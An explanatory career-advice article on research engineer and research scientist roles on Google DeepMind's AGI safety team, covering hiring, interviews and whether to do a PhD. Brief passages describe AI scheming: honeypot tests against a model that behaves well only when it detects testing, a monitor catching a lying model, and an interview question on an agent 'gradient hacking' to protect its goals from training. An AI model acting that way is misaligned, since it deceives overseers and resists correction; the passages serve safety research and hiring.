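# Research engineer or research scientist: career advice from Google DeepMind's AI safety researchers

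## The two roles and where the advice comes from

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Someone who wants to work in the field has to decide early whether to prepare mainly for building and running experiments or for choosing which experiments are worth running. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, these paths roughly correspond to the jobs of research engineer and research scientist. Safety researchers there, especially Rohin Shah, have given advice on this choice for years, and people who aren't specifically seeking a job at DeepMind also use their advice.

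### The team

Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which works on technical ways to prevent the most severe harms from AI. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team's work, which includes monitoring what AI agents write while they reason, studying how models work internally, and finding ways for a weak overseer to supervise a stronger system. ASAT also contributes to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its most advanced models.

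DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, though its structure has changed several times. In December 2019 the company's technical AGI group had three teams, including one for agent alignment led by Jan Leike, according to the podcast episode *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). By 2022 DeepMind had an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team. Shah and his colleague Geoffrey Irving explained the split in a hiring post, *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (2022). The Alignment Team generated approaches, running many small projects at once and relying on conceptual argument to judge whether a technique could work on much stronger systems. The Scalable Alignment Team tried the most promising approaches on the largest models available, in fewer and bigger projects.

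ASAT grew out of these two teams. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) report in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that it grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. At that point it had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. Frontier Safety has since spread across many other teams at Google.

### Scientist, engineer, software engineer

Shah and Irving define the job titles most clearly. Of the three roles, they expect research scientists to have the most research experience and the longest record of papers, and software engineers to be the best at designing and writing large programs with other people. Research engineers fall in between. Only the Scalable Alignment Team was hiring software engineers in 2022. It also wanted some research scientists from cognitive science, who would design experiments on human participants and needed no background in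 machine learning.

The same post lists many skills that the two teams needed between them, from conceptual work and writing papers to tuning experiments and maintaining fast, flexible software. Shah and Irving wanted to hire from the "Pareto frontier" of these skills. A candidate is on the frontier if nobody else is at least as good at every skill and better at one or more. A superb programmer with few research ideas can be on it, and so can a good programmer who also writes good papers. The titles therefore cover different parts of a continuous range of skill mixes, and Shah and Irving call the boundaries "blurry".

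The two roles overlap. Research engineers "can and do propose and lead projects if capable", and the post gives the example of a recent paper with a research engineer as last author, usually the senior person's position in machine learning. Scientists also have to code. When a reader asked whether a scientist hired for purely conceptual projects would need practical knowledge of machine learning, Shah replied under the hiring post that they would, and that they would have a coding interview. He had no fixed bar and could imagine hiring someone who did badly on the coding if their reasoning was excellent. But he did not trust conceptual reasoning from a person with very little understanding of how AI systems work in practice.

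The requirements for starting a project on the Alignment Team also did not depend on title, so an engineer who met them could lead one. A team member had to convince a manager that the project would reduce existential risk about as well as anything else they could be doing, and then persuade enough colleagues to join. Each project also needed a "theory of change", an account of how its results would reduce the risk.

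The team has since loosened the titles further. In their latest hiring post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that they think of the job as "member of technical staff" for everyone, with some people leaning more towards engineering or science. Candidates still see the older titles when they apply, though. On July 23, 2026, Google was advertising a London job on the same team as *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

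### Leads and contributors

Shah's career FAQ distinguishes the two roles by the kind of work a person does, regardless of job title. Shah and Irving sent candidates to it for more detail on the tradeoffs between roles. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as *FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers* and dates it January 4, 2021. The AI Alignment Forum's *Careers* page lists a post of the same name from about that year. Shah seems to have kept revising it, since the bibliography's AI-written abstract mentions jobs at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano announced only in April 2021.

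The wording quoted below comes from a copy of Shah's FAQ in Charlie Rogers-Smith's June 2022 guide for newcomers, Rogers-Smith (2022), *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Rogers-Smith writes that the guide's section on types of work is "almost all copied" from the FAQ, so it shows the FAQ roughly as it stood in spring 2022, with a few small additions in square brackets. At least one term may have changed. The bibliography's abstract has "research helper" where Rogers-Smith has "research contributor". Either Shah or Rogers-Smith probably replaced "helper", since it would be an odd word for a summarising program to invent.

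In this scheme, a research lead adds value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, and a research contributor mainly by carrying out projects quickly. Shah also divides both roles into theoretical and empirical work. A theoretical lead mostly thinks and writes, perhaps with a little programming, and produces proofs or conceptual arguments. Theoretical contributors hardly existed in 2022 outside ARC. An empirical lead proposes projects that achieve or explain something new with current machine learning systems, and empirical contributors work on a team that carries them out. Shah adds two other paths: professors, who are leads who also teach and take on graduate students, and software engineers, who build the tools everyone else depends on, such as a framework for running neural networks too large to fit on one chip.

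DeepMind's research scientists correspond roughly to empirical leads and its research engineers to empirical contributors. Shah says DeepMind makes the difference explicit, whereas OpenAI used "member of technical staff" for both. (Rogers-Smith added Anthropic in brackets.) The match is only rough because DeepMind let both leads and contributors run projects but expected it only of the scientists, so an engineer could do the job well without ever proposing one. Shah drew the distinction mainly because people with PhDs tended to fill the lead roles.

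He adds that nobody can fully separate the two activities, because leads need some skill in execution and contributors need some skill in choosing how to move forward. Suppose a scientist proposes to test whether a monitoring program can catch a language model that lies, and an engineer runs the test. On the first run, the monitor catches nearly every lie. This might be a real finding, or the test might be too easy, or a bug might be leaking the right answer to the monitor. The engineer has to judge which is right and choose the next run accordingly, perhaps several times a day. If the scientist has to make each of these decisions, the project will move very slowly. A scientist who has never run such a test will also struggle to tell whether a proposed project would take two weeks or six months.

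Adam Gleave, another alignment researcher, borrowed Shah's term. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, 2024) describes a research lead as someone who generates and filters research ideas and "determines how to respond to results". The engineer in the example above already helps decide how to respond to results, which makes the overlap between the roles easier to see.

### Research taste

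Research taste separates leads from contributors more sharply than any other skill. In a footnote to a draft of his guide, Rogers-Smith defines it as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, and refers the reader to Shah's FAQ. *What's the causal effect of a PhD* (2022), a post from the same month, defines it more widely, as the ability to repeatedly pick the next problem to work on and give good reasons for the choice. This definition is more useful here because it also covers the steps within a project, which explains why an engineer needs taste as well.

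One project by DeepMind's Alignment Team succeeded as science but was a poor choice for reducing risk, which was the team's stated purpose. In 2022 Shah and Irving listed an attempt to explain grokking among the team's current projects. Grokking is a puzzling effect in which a neural network first learns its training examples almost perfectly while doing badly on new ones, and then, after much more training, suddenly does well on the new ones too. The researchers found an explanation and used it to predict several new phenomena correctly. But they had hoped that understanding how training works would help make AI systems safer, and Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that this hope had "mostly not panned out". They decided to put no more effort into this work because they had more promising things to do.

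The team's honeypot evaluations give a model an opportunity for sabotage that a well-behaved model would be very unlikely to take. Shah and Farquhar explain that projects to test whether a model is aligned are usually important or tractable but not both. A test that no deceptive model could fool would be very important, but they see little prospect of building one. Honeypots are a compromise that aims to be both useful and feasible. The researchers base them on real situations from the model's deployment, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a test and behave well because of it. Shah and Farquhar doubt that this would catch a very competent schemer, but it might catch an early and clumsy one, which would be strong evidence that the danger is real.

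This is the team's judgement of its own work, and the honeypots have the advantage of being recent. The grokking project presumably also had a respectable theory of change in 2022. Good research taste means making better bets on average, so one failed bet is weak evidence that a researcher lacks it.

Knowing when to drop a research direction is also part of it. In 2024 the team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, focused on sparse autoencoders. This method breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that a person can read. When the researchers tried it on a range of practical tasks, they got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

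### Who is giving the advice

According to his biography at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Shah did his PhD at Berkeley from 2014 to 2020 and became convinced partway through that AI safety was important. He joined CHAI in his fourth year and went to DeepMind as a research scientist after his PhD, so he describes the engineer's job from the lead's point of view. Besides the FAQ and the hiring posts, there are two long interviews with him by 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. One is Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, published on June 9. Wiblin recorded the other on December 4, 2025, and published it in 2026.

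The oldest advice is Jan Leike's, and it dates from when the field was much smaller. He was a research scientist at DeepMind when he gave the interview in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, published on March 16, 2018. He had joined DeepMind after a PhD and a short research post at Oxford, and by 2021 he was head of alignment at OpenAI, as 80,000 Hours recounted when it interviewed him again. He now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

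Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team when he and Shah wrote the 2022 post. Neel Nanda leads ASAT's work on interpretability. He published a guide in 2025, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, and has given interviews to 80,000 Hours. Seb Farquhar wrote the July 2026 hiring post with Shah, and they also worked together on the team's accounts of its research in 2024 and 2026.

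None of this is official company guidance. Shah's interviews give his own opinions, and he has long been careful about the distinction. Issues of his Alignment Newsletter, such as *A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, carried a notice that they represented his views and not his employer's.

The hiring posts have a different problem, since their writers want people to apply. Shah and Irving may well be right that candidates often overestimate what the team is looking for, but recruiters would have reason to say so even if it weren't true. Farquhar and Shah openly acknowledge their recruiting aim. They list what distinguishes their team from its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI, concede that each trait has drawbacks, and say they wrote the list mainly to attract candidates who like the approach. Nanda helped Rogers-Smith start his guide and Shah gave feedback on it, so its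 agreement with DeepMind's researchers is weak evidence for their advice.

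## Choosing a role and showing that you fit it

In his FAQ, Shah lists the skills each kind of role needs and usually says how strong they should be. The levels below come from the copy in Rogers-Smith's guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Machine-learning engineering means writing and debugging the code that trains and runs models.

| Role | Research taste | Alignment knowledge | Programming | Machine-learning engineering |
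|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical lead | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Empirical contributor | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Varies by job, usually strong |
| Theoretical lead | Extremely strong | Strong | Perhaps a little | No level |
| Software engineer | No level | No level | No level | No level |

Empirical leads also need strong knowledge of machine learning. For theoretical leads, Shah adds "extremely strong epistemics", which roughly means reasoning well about things that nobody can check yet. A failed experiment often exposes a bad idea, but theorists get much less of this feedback and can stay wrong for a long time, so they need better judgement to begin with.

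Shah doesn't rate the skills that a software engineer needs. He advises people to aim for that job only if they already have the skills or can gain them quickly, or if they could become world-class at it but not at any of the other paths.

The ratings in the two empirical rows are nearly reversed, but none is below moderate, so early preparation is much the same for both roles. Rogers-Smith suggests learning the basics of deep learning, implementing some models and getting some research experience, then choosing according to what you enjoy and do well. For preparation after that, he considers reproducing published papers essential for contributors and research experience essential for leads, with each still useful for the other role.

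The skills also take different amounts of time to learn. In his 2025 guide, Neel Nanda sorts them by how quickly learners find out whether they did well. Someone who writes and debugs an experiment knows within hours. Learning when to abandon a project takes weeks, and learning to come up with good ideas takes months. He tells beginners to start with the fast skills, advice that suits future engineers and scientists equally well.

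Someone who hopes to lead projects can still practise research taste early on, and Nanda suggests exercises that give faster feedback. One is to score your own research ideas out of ten before seeing a mentor's scores, then ask about the biggest disagreements. Another is to stop reading a paper after the introduction and predict its methods and main results.

### What DeepMind tested in 2022

"Strong" and "moderate" are vague, since Shah doesn't say compared with whom. He and Irving gave engineers a more concrete standard in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. The team would probably want to interview a candidate who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in "a few hundred hours" and whose interests matched the team's.

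Three hundred hours is about seven and a half weeks of full-time work, or seven months at ten hours a week. Part of that time goes to finding problems, because papers usually leave out details that affect the result, and a mistake in training code often makes a model slightly worse without causing an error message. To reproduce a paper, a person has to notice that something is wrong, think of possible causes and test them one at a time. This is most of what an empirical contributor does, so the test was a good one. But it is little evidence of whether the person can choose a worthwhile question, because the question comes from the paper.

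The interviews followed DeepMind's usual process. A candidate for a scientist job listed four phases under the post, and Shah confirmed them:

1. An initial chat with the recruitment team.
2. Technical interviews, which consisted of a quiz and a coding interview.
3. Research interviews.
4. A culture interview, which Shah thought took place at the same time as the research interviews.

Shah told an applicant for an engineering job that the quiz questions on mathematics, statistics and machine learning were mostly factual or theoretical, though candidates might have to derive some results on the spot. The quiz was the same across DeepMind, so it tested general technical knowledge that a candidate could revise. He thought the recruiter probably knew more about it than he did.

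The application form also had separate questions about the candidate's interest in alignment. When the team relied on cover letters, Shah found it hard to tell people who weren't interested from people who hadn't bothered to explain their interest. So many people applied that he needed to filter out the uninterested ones before the interviews.

Shah made a narrow allowance for scientists who did badly in the coding interview. He had in mind someone who did "merely okay" on the machine-learning interview, but whose past work and other interviews both showed excellent conceptual reasoning. His reason was that the Alignment Team had many mainly conceptual projects, so it isn't clear that the Scalable Alignment Team would have been as lenient.

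### The "gradient hack" question

Shah and Irving gave one example of a conceptual interview question: would an assistive agent "gradient hack" if it learned about its own training process? An assistive agent is an AI system meant to help a person. Developers train a model by making many small adjustments to it, which they calculate from a quantity called the gradient. A model that gradient hacks deliberately acts to steer those adjustments, for instance to keep its current goals from changing.

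The question has no correct answer because it leaves out too much. A candidate might start by asking what the agent wants. If it wants to do whatever the person really wants, and knows that it understands those wishes imperfectly, it has little reason to interfere with further training, which would probably improve its understanding. If it has a fixed and slightly wrong idea of what the person wants, it might expect training to replace that idea and try to prevent this. The candidate could then ask whether knowing about training would give the agent any practical way to influence it. A good answer would keep this question separate from the question of what the agent wants.

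Shah and Irving wanted to see how a person approaches a confusing and badly specified question, since alignment researchers face such questions all the time. Candidates who didn't know the term could ask what it meant. They needed to understand the basic motivation for alignment and be able to reason about AI systems that didn't exist yet, but the team didn't expect them to have read hundreds of posts and papers or to have a plan for solving the whole problem.

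Google DeepMind repeated the example almost word for word in its hiring post of February 2025. By then anyone who had read the earlier post could have prepared an answer, so the example is more useful as a sample of the kind of question to expect. Candidates can practise by taking other vague questions and working out what the answers depend on, ideally with someone who will raise objections.

### The interviews in 2026

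In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah said that candidates apply through Google's form and that the team strongly encourages them to attach a short two-paragraph note. One paragraph should explain why the person would be a good fit, and the other why they want to work with the team. Farquhar and Shah ask for blunt language and real reasons, and say that bullet points are fine. They warn that a person will read the note and will dislike jargon and empty phrases.

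The team then screens the notes and CVs together. Farquhar and Shah want people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, who take initiative, and who put the team first. A CV rarely shows what someone believes about AGI, so an applicant who has never worked on extreme risks from AI needs to use the note to explain why they want to change direction.

Candidates who pass have a short screening interview on a few things that matter to the team. Farquhar and Shah designed it so that long practice wouldn't help much, and it includes no LeetCode problems, the short programming puzzles that many technology companies use in hiring. A fairly small number go on to about four longer remote interviews on a range of topics. A very small number then have interviews to match them with a particular team. The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months.

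Candidates may use coding agents without limit in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. They set the interviews but give no pass rates, so this is only their prediction, though it fits what they want to measure. They still require researchers to be fairly skilled engineers, but they "mostly care about how productive you will be with strong coding agents". A candidate who writes everything by hand shows a skill they no longer particularly need. The tasks are presumably also hard to finish by hand in the time allowed.

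For the London engineering job, Google required at least a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants also needed three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and experience working with research teams. Google preferred people who had worked on the safety of advanced models or had trained large ones.

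### Which preparation still helps

Practising programming puzzles is no longer very useful for getting onto this team. Rogers-Smith recommended it mainly for getting into a training programme at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, so DeepMind candidates may never have had a strong reason to do much of it. Revising facts for a quiz probably also helps less than it did in 2022, at least for the screening interview.

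The 2022 test of reproducing a paper measures how fast someone codes unaided, so it makes little sense for a team that wants to know how fast they work with an agent. A finished reproduction is also weaker evidence about an applicant, since the agent may have done most of it. Reproducing a paper is still a good way to learn if the person checks the agent's work. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method beats the standard one by five points, and an agent's reproduction finds the same gap. The applicant reads the code and discovers that the agent tuned the new method carefully but left the standard one on its default settings, so the match was partly luck. An applicant who can find this kind of mistake and explain it in a public write-up has shown work that the agent didn't do for them.

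Nanda's guide supports this emphasis on public work. He describes hiring as an uncertain bet because managers have little information and every applicant tries to look like a perfect fit. Managers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the best evidence is good research that anyone can read. If an applicant's record is strong enough, managers may use interviews only to check for warning signs and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

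He looks for people who have taken projects from start to finish, can turn an idea into a well-designed experiment, and are sceptical of results, especially their own. Good research taste is rare and very valuable. Productivity and conscientiousness also matter a great deal, but they are hard to judge in an interview, so managers rely on past work and references. Nanda considers most references useless because referees exaggerate, and he mainly trusts those from people he knows or whose habits he understands. This gives an advantage to applicants who have worked with a mentor the hiring team knows, which seems hard on newcomers to the field.

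Nanda distinguishes between writing experiments quickly and what he calls deep engineering skill, which includes navigating a large codebase and designing complex software that other people can maintain. Deep engineering skill matters more at a big company than in a university. He writes that weak engineering is among the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise seem promising. He wrote this in 2025, before the July 2026 post, and already expected AI to automate deep engineering more slowly than the shallow kind.

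At least one DeepMind job advertisement supports his view. An undated listing for engineers who protect DeepMind's models against misuse includes experience of using coding agents "with strong architectural judgment", meaning a good sense of how the parts of a large program should fit together. So an applicant who wants to practise engineering should probably spend less time writing small programs from memory and more time changing large ones with an agent, reading what it produces and deciding what to reject.

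### Two applicants

Helen, an invented applicant, has written storage software at a bank for eight years, in a codebase she shares with dozens of colleagues. She has published no papers and has never trained a neural network.

In 2022 she would have suited the software engineering job on the Scalable Alignment Team very well. Shah and Irving wanted experience with fast code and large shared codebases, and didn't expect any machine learning. For a research engineering job she would first have had to learn enough to reproduce a paper and pass the quiz. Her background would have counted for more on the Scalable Alignment Team than on the Alignment Team, where many projects used smaller models and were easier to engineer. She had little chance of a scientist's job without a research record. The advice in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* was more encouraging: strong software engineers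 could apply for empirical contributor roles straight away, even without a machine-learning background. (Shah reviewed that article, so it isn't independent of his own advice.)

Helen can still apply in 2026, because the team has some roles that depend mainly on engineering skill. Her years in software easily meet Google's minimum, but she may fall short on experience with research teams. She could gain that experience by helping a research group with its software for a few months. She has to use the note to explain why she wants to leave banking for AI safety, because nothing in her CV shows why. In the engineering interviews, her experience should help her see when an agent has designed something badly. If she insists on coding by hand instead of using agents, she will probably fail, however good her code is.

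Tomasz, another invented example, has published two respected papers on how an AI system might hide its goals. The papers contain careful arguments but no experiments. His programs are slow and often break.

In 2022 he was close to the exception Shah described. He could have applied to the Alignment Team as a scientist and had some chance even if he did badly on the coding, as long as he knew how models work in practice and reasoned very well in the other interviews. As an engineer, he would probably have failed the reproduction test.

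His position in 2026 is harder to judge. An agent can write much of the code he used to struggle with, which removes some of his disadvantage. But Farquhar and Shah now say researchers have to be fairly skilled engineers, and they don't repeat the earlier allowance for people who reason well but code badly. The team also wants more people who can put safety measures into practice. Google DeepMind still aims to hire excellent people and adapt the team to them, but according to a footnote to the July post, it has less freedom to do this than before because it has taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

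Tomasz's biggest risk in the interview is accepting an agent's program that runs smoothly but measures the wrong thing. To prepare, he could take a claim from one of his papers, design a small experiment to test it and have an agent build it. He should then try to disprove the result before he believes it. This would use his conceptual ability and give him the engineering practice he lacks. If he published the experiment, the team would have more than his arguments to look at.

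## Whether to do a PhD first

Neither Helen nor Tomasz would need a PhD to apply to DeepMind in 2026. People who advise doing one first may mean that employers require it, or that it teaches research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere. DeepMind once required a PhD for its scientist jobs but has relaxed that rule in stages. Whether a PhD is the best training for leading research is much harder to settle.

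### What DeepMind requires

In the FAQ that Rogers-Smith copied into *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Shah writes that DeepMind explicitly required PhDs for research scientists but not for research engineers. According to the hiring post from the same spring, DeepMind would accept a scientist without a PhD who could show "comparable research skill", though Shah and Irving added that they didn't expect to see such candidates in practice. It's odd that the two texts differ, since Shah worked on both. He may have written the FAQ sentence in 2021 and never revised it, or the company's official rule may have been stricter than the team's practice.

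In February 2025, Google DeepMind repeated the sentence about comparable skill but left out the bracketed warning. The surrounding sentences are nearly the same as in 2022, so the omission was probably deliberate. By then Neel Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, was running the team's interpretability work.

Farquhar and Shah don't mention PhDs in their July 2026 post. Google noted in its London advertisement for engineers that month that the team also had openings for research scientists, but it listed no separate requirements for them. The closest guide is a scientist job in a related area, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), which requires at least a bachelor's degree in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. A much more senior job on another safety team, Google DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini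 Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience.

These minimums only determine who can apply. Google doesn't publish how many of its safety scientists lack PhDs, and they could be a small share. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a PhD from a prestigious lab makes busy people more likely to spend time on someone's work. But he thinks the degree often matters little if the person has a good research record, wherever they built it.

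### Shah's argument from who leads projects

Shah recommends PhDs mainly for the training. He noticed that most people who chose and led research projects had PhDs, even at organisations that didn't ask for one. He concluded that PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn in other ways.

This is a reasonable guess, but the pattern has other explanations. Good PhD programmes select people who already show promise as researchers, and people who want to lead research are more likely to apply. A new PhD graduate has also had about five more years of practice than a new bachelor's graduate. Shah doesn't compare PhD graduates with similar people who spent the same years doing research elsewhere, which would be necessary to find out how much the PhD itself adds.

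He also doesn't claim that the degree is essential. According to the copied passage, in April 2022 "I could name 10 people without PhDs" who worked as research leads and seemed clearly worth funding. The "I" is probably Shah rather than Rogers-Smith, because the sentence has none of the square brackets that Rogers-Smith used for several of his additions, and the machine-written abstract of Shah's FAQ also mentions several research leads without PhDs.

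These ten people show that the route existed when the field was small, but not how often it worked, because nobody counted the people who tried it and failed. Shah added that several of the ten might plausibly do much better work in five years if they got a PhD instead of carrying on as they were.

### The 2022 exchange about research taste

Rogers-Smith's guide prompted a graduate student named Gavin to ask how much of this was cause and effect. In *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, he considered the leading explanation, that a PhD improves research taste. He thought this depended entirely on whether the adviser had good taste and enough time for the student. He put the chance of improvement at about 70% with such an adviser, and at about 20% if he knew nothing about the adviser.

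Together these guesses imply that good advisers are rare. If students with poor advisers never improve, then two students in seven must have good advisers, since 70% of two-sevenths is 20%. If some students with poor advisers do improve, the share with good ones is even smaller.

Shah answered about 95% in both cases, but he was answering the easier question of whether a PhD improves someone's taste at all, and he had in mind a student who goes to Berkeley straight after a bachelor's or master's degree. He doubted that everything depended on the adviser, because students also get frequent feedback from each other and can quickly try many ideas and learn from what happens. He was a bit sceptical that they pick up taste just by reading lots of papers. He admitted that his estimate might depend largely on the student being at Berkeley, since he didn't know other universities well.

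Gavin agreed about Berkeley and said he had been thinking of roughly the top 200 universities in the world. He then asked the harder question of whether a PhD improves taste more than four or more years of independent work alongside a full-time job.

Shah and Gavin disagreed much less than 95% and 20% suggest. Almost anyone who spends five years choosing research problems will get somewhat better at it, so Shah's figure is a poor reason to enrol. Gavin's test is better because it compares the PhD with an alternative, but a research engineer has a stronger alternative than evenings and weekends. Neither man put a number on how a PhD compares with that stronger alternative. Gavin couldn't find any research on the question and suggested an experiment in which people who were torn over a PhD offer would let chance decide. He called the idea "slow and daft", but it would answer the question better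 than a guess.

Marius Hobbhahn, who was doing a PhD at the time, joined the discussion to argue against doing one in most cases. He had learned to understand one topic deeply and to keep working on a problem when nobody could help him, but he thought people could learn most of this elsewhere "with less suffering". He recommended applying for research jobs in industry and treating not doing a PhD as the default, even for people who hoped to end up in research. His main exception was people who want to become professors, since they almost always need the degree.

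His advice works only for people who can get such a job, and he offered no evidence that they learn as much there as in a PhD. He did have some experience of a PhD, as did Shah, who finished his and thinks well of the training. Each of them has tried only one route and can only guess how the other would have gone.

### Feedback from a mentor

Adam Gleave's 2024 argument for PhDs is more specific than Shah's because he explains how the training could work. Testing a research idea might take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes one idea a week could therefore get about 250 judgements from a mentor over five years, compared with ten finished projects. Gleave advises students to learn the reasoning behind these judgements, and to practise predicting what their adviser and several other good researchers would think.

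A mentor's opinion is an imperfect substitute for the result. An adviser with poor judgement can teach a student to make the same mistakes 250 times. Even good researchers misjudge what a project will do for safety, as Shah's team did with grokking. Gleave partly agrees. He thinks a PhD teaches people to predict whether a project will succeed but does very little to teach them whether its success would matter for safety, which they have to learn from safety researchers elsewhere.

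When a reader objected that many PhDs teach bad methods, Gleave agreed that students should avoid labs that care only about publishing. But he thought a student could learn a lot without an outstanding adviser. PhD students learn to compare a new method with a sensible baseline, to repeat an experiment with different random starting points, and to report how uncertain the result is. He often finds these basics missing from the work of people in AI safety who haven't had a PhD or close mentoring. He also conceded that some of the graduates' success might be due to PhD programs admitting people who were already likely to succeed.

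*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a PhD in Germany, takes nearly the opposite view of feedback. Projects there took months or years, and students might see their supervisor once a week, who often wasn't an expert on their topic. Companies and nonprofits usually offer a team to learn from and more frequent conversations with a manager. Yet the writer lists research taste among the good reasons to do a PhD, because students get to practice having ideas, watching them fail and trying again, while an employee whose boss chooses every project doesn't.

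Both writers describe roughly weekly meetings, so they mostly disagree about how good those meetings are. They also agree that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. Gleave recommends PhDs to people who want to develop and lead their own research agendas. He advises people who want to be very strong empirical contributors to join a great team as research engineers, because they will more quickly learn to carry out projects there than in a PhD.

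Newcomers can also find mentors without joining a university or a company. Nanda supervises people through MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced alignment researchers. He takes about eight people every six months or so, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. Gleave considers an hour every other week the minimum for most people. In early 2025, Google DeepMind reported that about ten members of Shah's team did substantial mentoring outside the company and had supervised about 50 researchers in the past year. A few months of this is probably too short to learn to set a research agenda, but it lets you find out whether you like research before committing to five years of it.

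### Research without the largest models

Universities can't usually train or inspect the most advanced commercial models. In Wiblin and Harris's 2023 interview with Shah, a listener asked whether this made a PhD less valuable. Shah answered that PhDs had become much better in one respect. When he was a student, CHAI was basically the only place to do a PhD on AI safety, so most people had to choose an unrelated topic. By 2023 far more students could work on safety during the degree, even if not on the largest models.

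He thought access mattered a lot for research that uses one AI system to supervise another or search for its faults, but less for interpretability and for finding faults by hand in small language models. He considered these last two topics about as worthwhile as the ones that need the largest models, so a PhD on either seemed reasonable to him.

His answer still holds up fairly well. The writer who quit in Germany calls limited computing power a "medium-sized" problem, since academics can often test an idea on a small model, but remembers regularly giving up on experiments that needed too much computing power. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah wrote that their team often has ideas for projects that gain little from being done inside a leading AI company and can be better done outside one. A student who can find an adviser for one of these projects has a much better reason to do a PhD than a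 student who would spend five years on something unrelated.

### How Nanda came to lead a team

Nanda graduated in mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and nearly went into finance. Instead he spent a year on internships at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, DeepMind and CHAI, none of which quite suited him. He then joined Anthropic to work under Chris Olah, who had founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks.

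After leaving Anthropic, he worked on his own and explained how a small network had learned a type of addition in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. He says this was the first research he felt he had led. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, the host introduces him as a research engineer at Google DeepMind. He had joined expecting to work as an individual researcher, but a few months later the head of the interpretability team stepped down and Nanda gradually took over.

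By 2025 he was 26 and leading a team of about eight. He told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, though he thought he was good at taking opportunities. He had entered a tiny field just before it grew, when someone could very quickly become one of its most experienced people. He also joked that the most important thing was not wasting five years on a PhD.

Nanda's career shows that an engineer without a PhD can end up leading research at DeepMind. A student can learn little about the odds from it, since we hear about him because he succeeded. A student following his path in 2026 will enter a field of hundreds of people, and can't count on a team leader leaving at the right time. Nanda also had Olah as a mentor, and few PhD students could find one as good. If anything, his story supports Gleave's view that mentors matter, but not the view that they have to work at a university.

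Nanda sees a PhD as a place to learn and thinks students are wrong to assume they have to finish. If a serious organisation offers them a research job that they expect to go better than the PhD, he thinks they should take it. He persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team, and he admits this makes him biased. He also thinks PhDs are often better than industry for learning to set new research agendas, because students are free to work on almost anything.

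### Moving from engineer to lead

Rogers-Smith also describes a route in which someone starts as a research engineer and gradually takes on the work of a lead. Its main drawback is that an engineer has less time for research than a PhD student. Gleave is more pessimistic, since managers in industry often set the research agenda and leave engineers few chances to explore their own ideas. He recommends a contributor job mostly for the first year or two, and warns that anyone who does a PhD afterwards will take a large pay cut.

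Shah's team seems better suited to this route than the companies Gleave has in mind. In 2025, Shah wrote that people could still generally choose their own projects, much as on the Alignment Team in 2022. The Frontier Safety half of the team assigned somewhat more of its work. So an engineer could practise choosing projects on Shah's team, but anyone who wants to become a lead should ask how often engineers do this, since Nanda warns that some industry teams just want an engineer.

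### A student choosing in late 2026

Maya, an invented student, will finish a computer science degree in summer 2027 and eventually wants to lead research. She can start a five-year PhD on AI safety, or take an engineering job at a small safety nonprofit and try to move to DeepMind later. She can't apply to Shah's team straight away, because Google asks for three years' experience even from engineers.

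Her choice depends partly on when AI will be able to do a safety researcher's whole job. Suppose this happens in summer 2030 on a short forecast and in summer 2040 on a long one, and that her research stops being useful then.

| Route | AI arrives in 2030 | AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD | 3 years of PhD research | 5 years of PhD research, then 8 years of work |
| Engineering job | 3 years of work | 13 years of work |

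If a year in the job counts as 1 unit of useful work, a year of the PhD might count as half a unit, since Maya would spend part of it on courses and practice projects. On the short forecast, she would do 1.5 units in the PhD and 3 in the job, so she should take the job.

On the long forecast, the job gives her 13 units. The PhD gives her 2.5, so she needs at least 10.5 from the eight years after it, or about 1.3 a year. The PhD is therefore the better choice if it makes her at least a third more useful in each of those years than the job would. If she thinks the two dates are equally likely, it has to make her 50% more useful.

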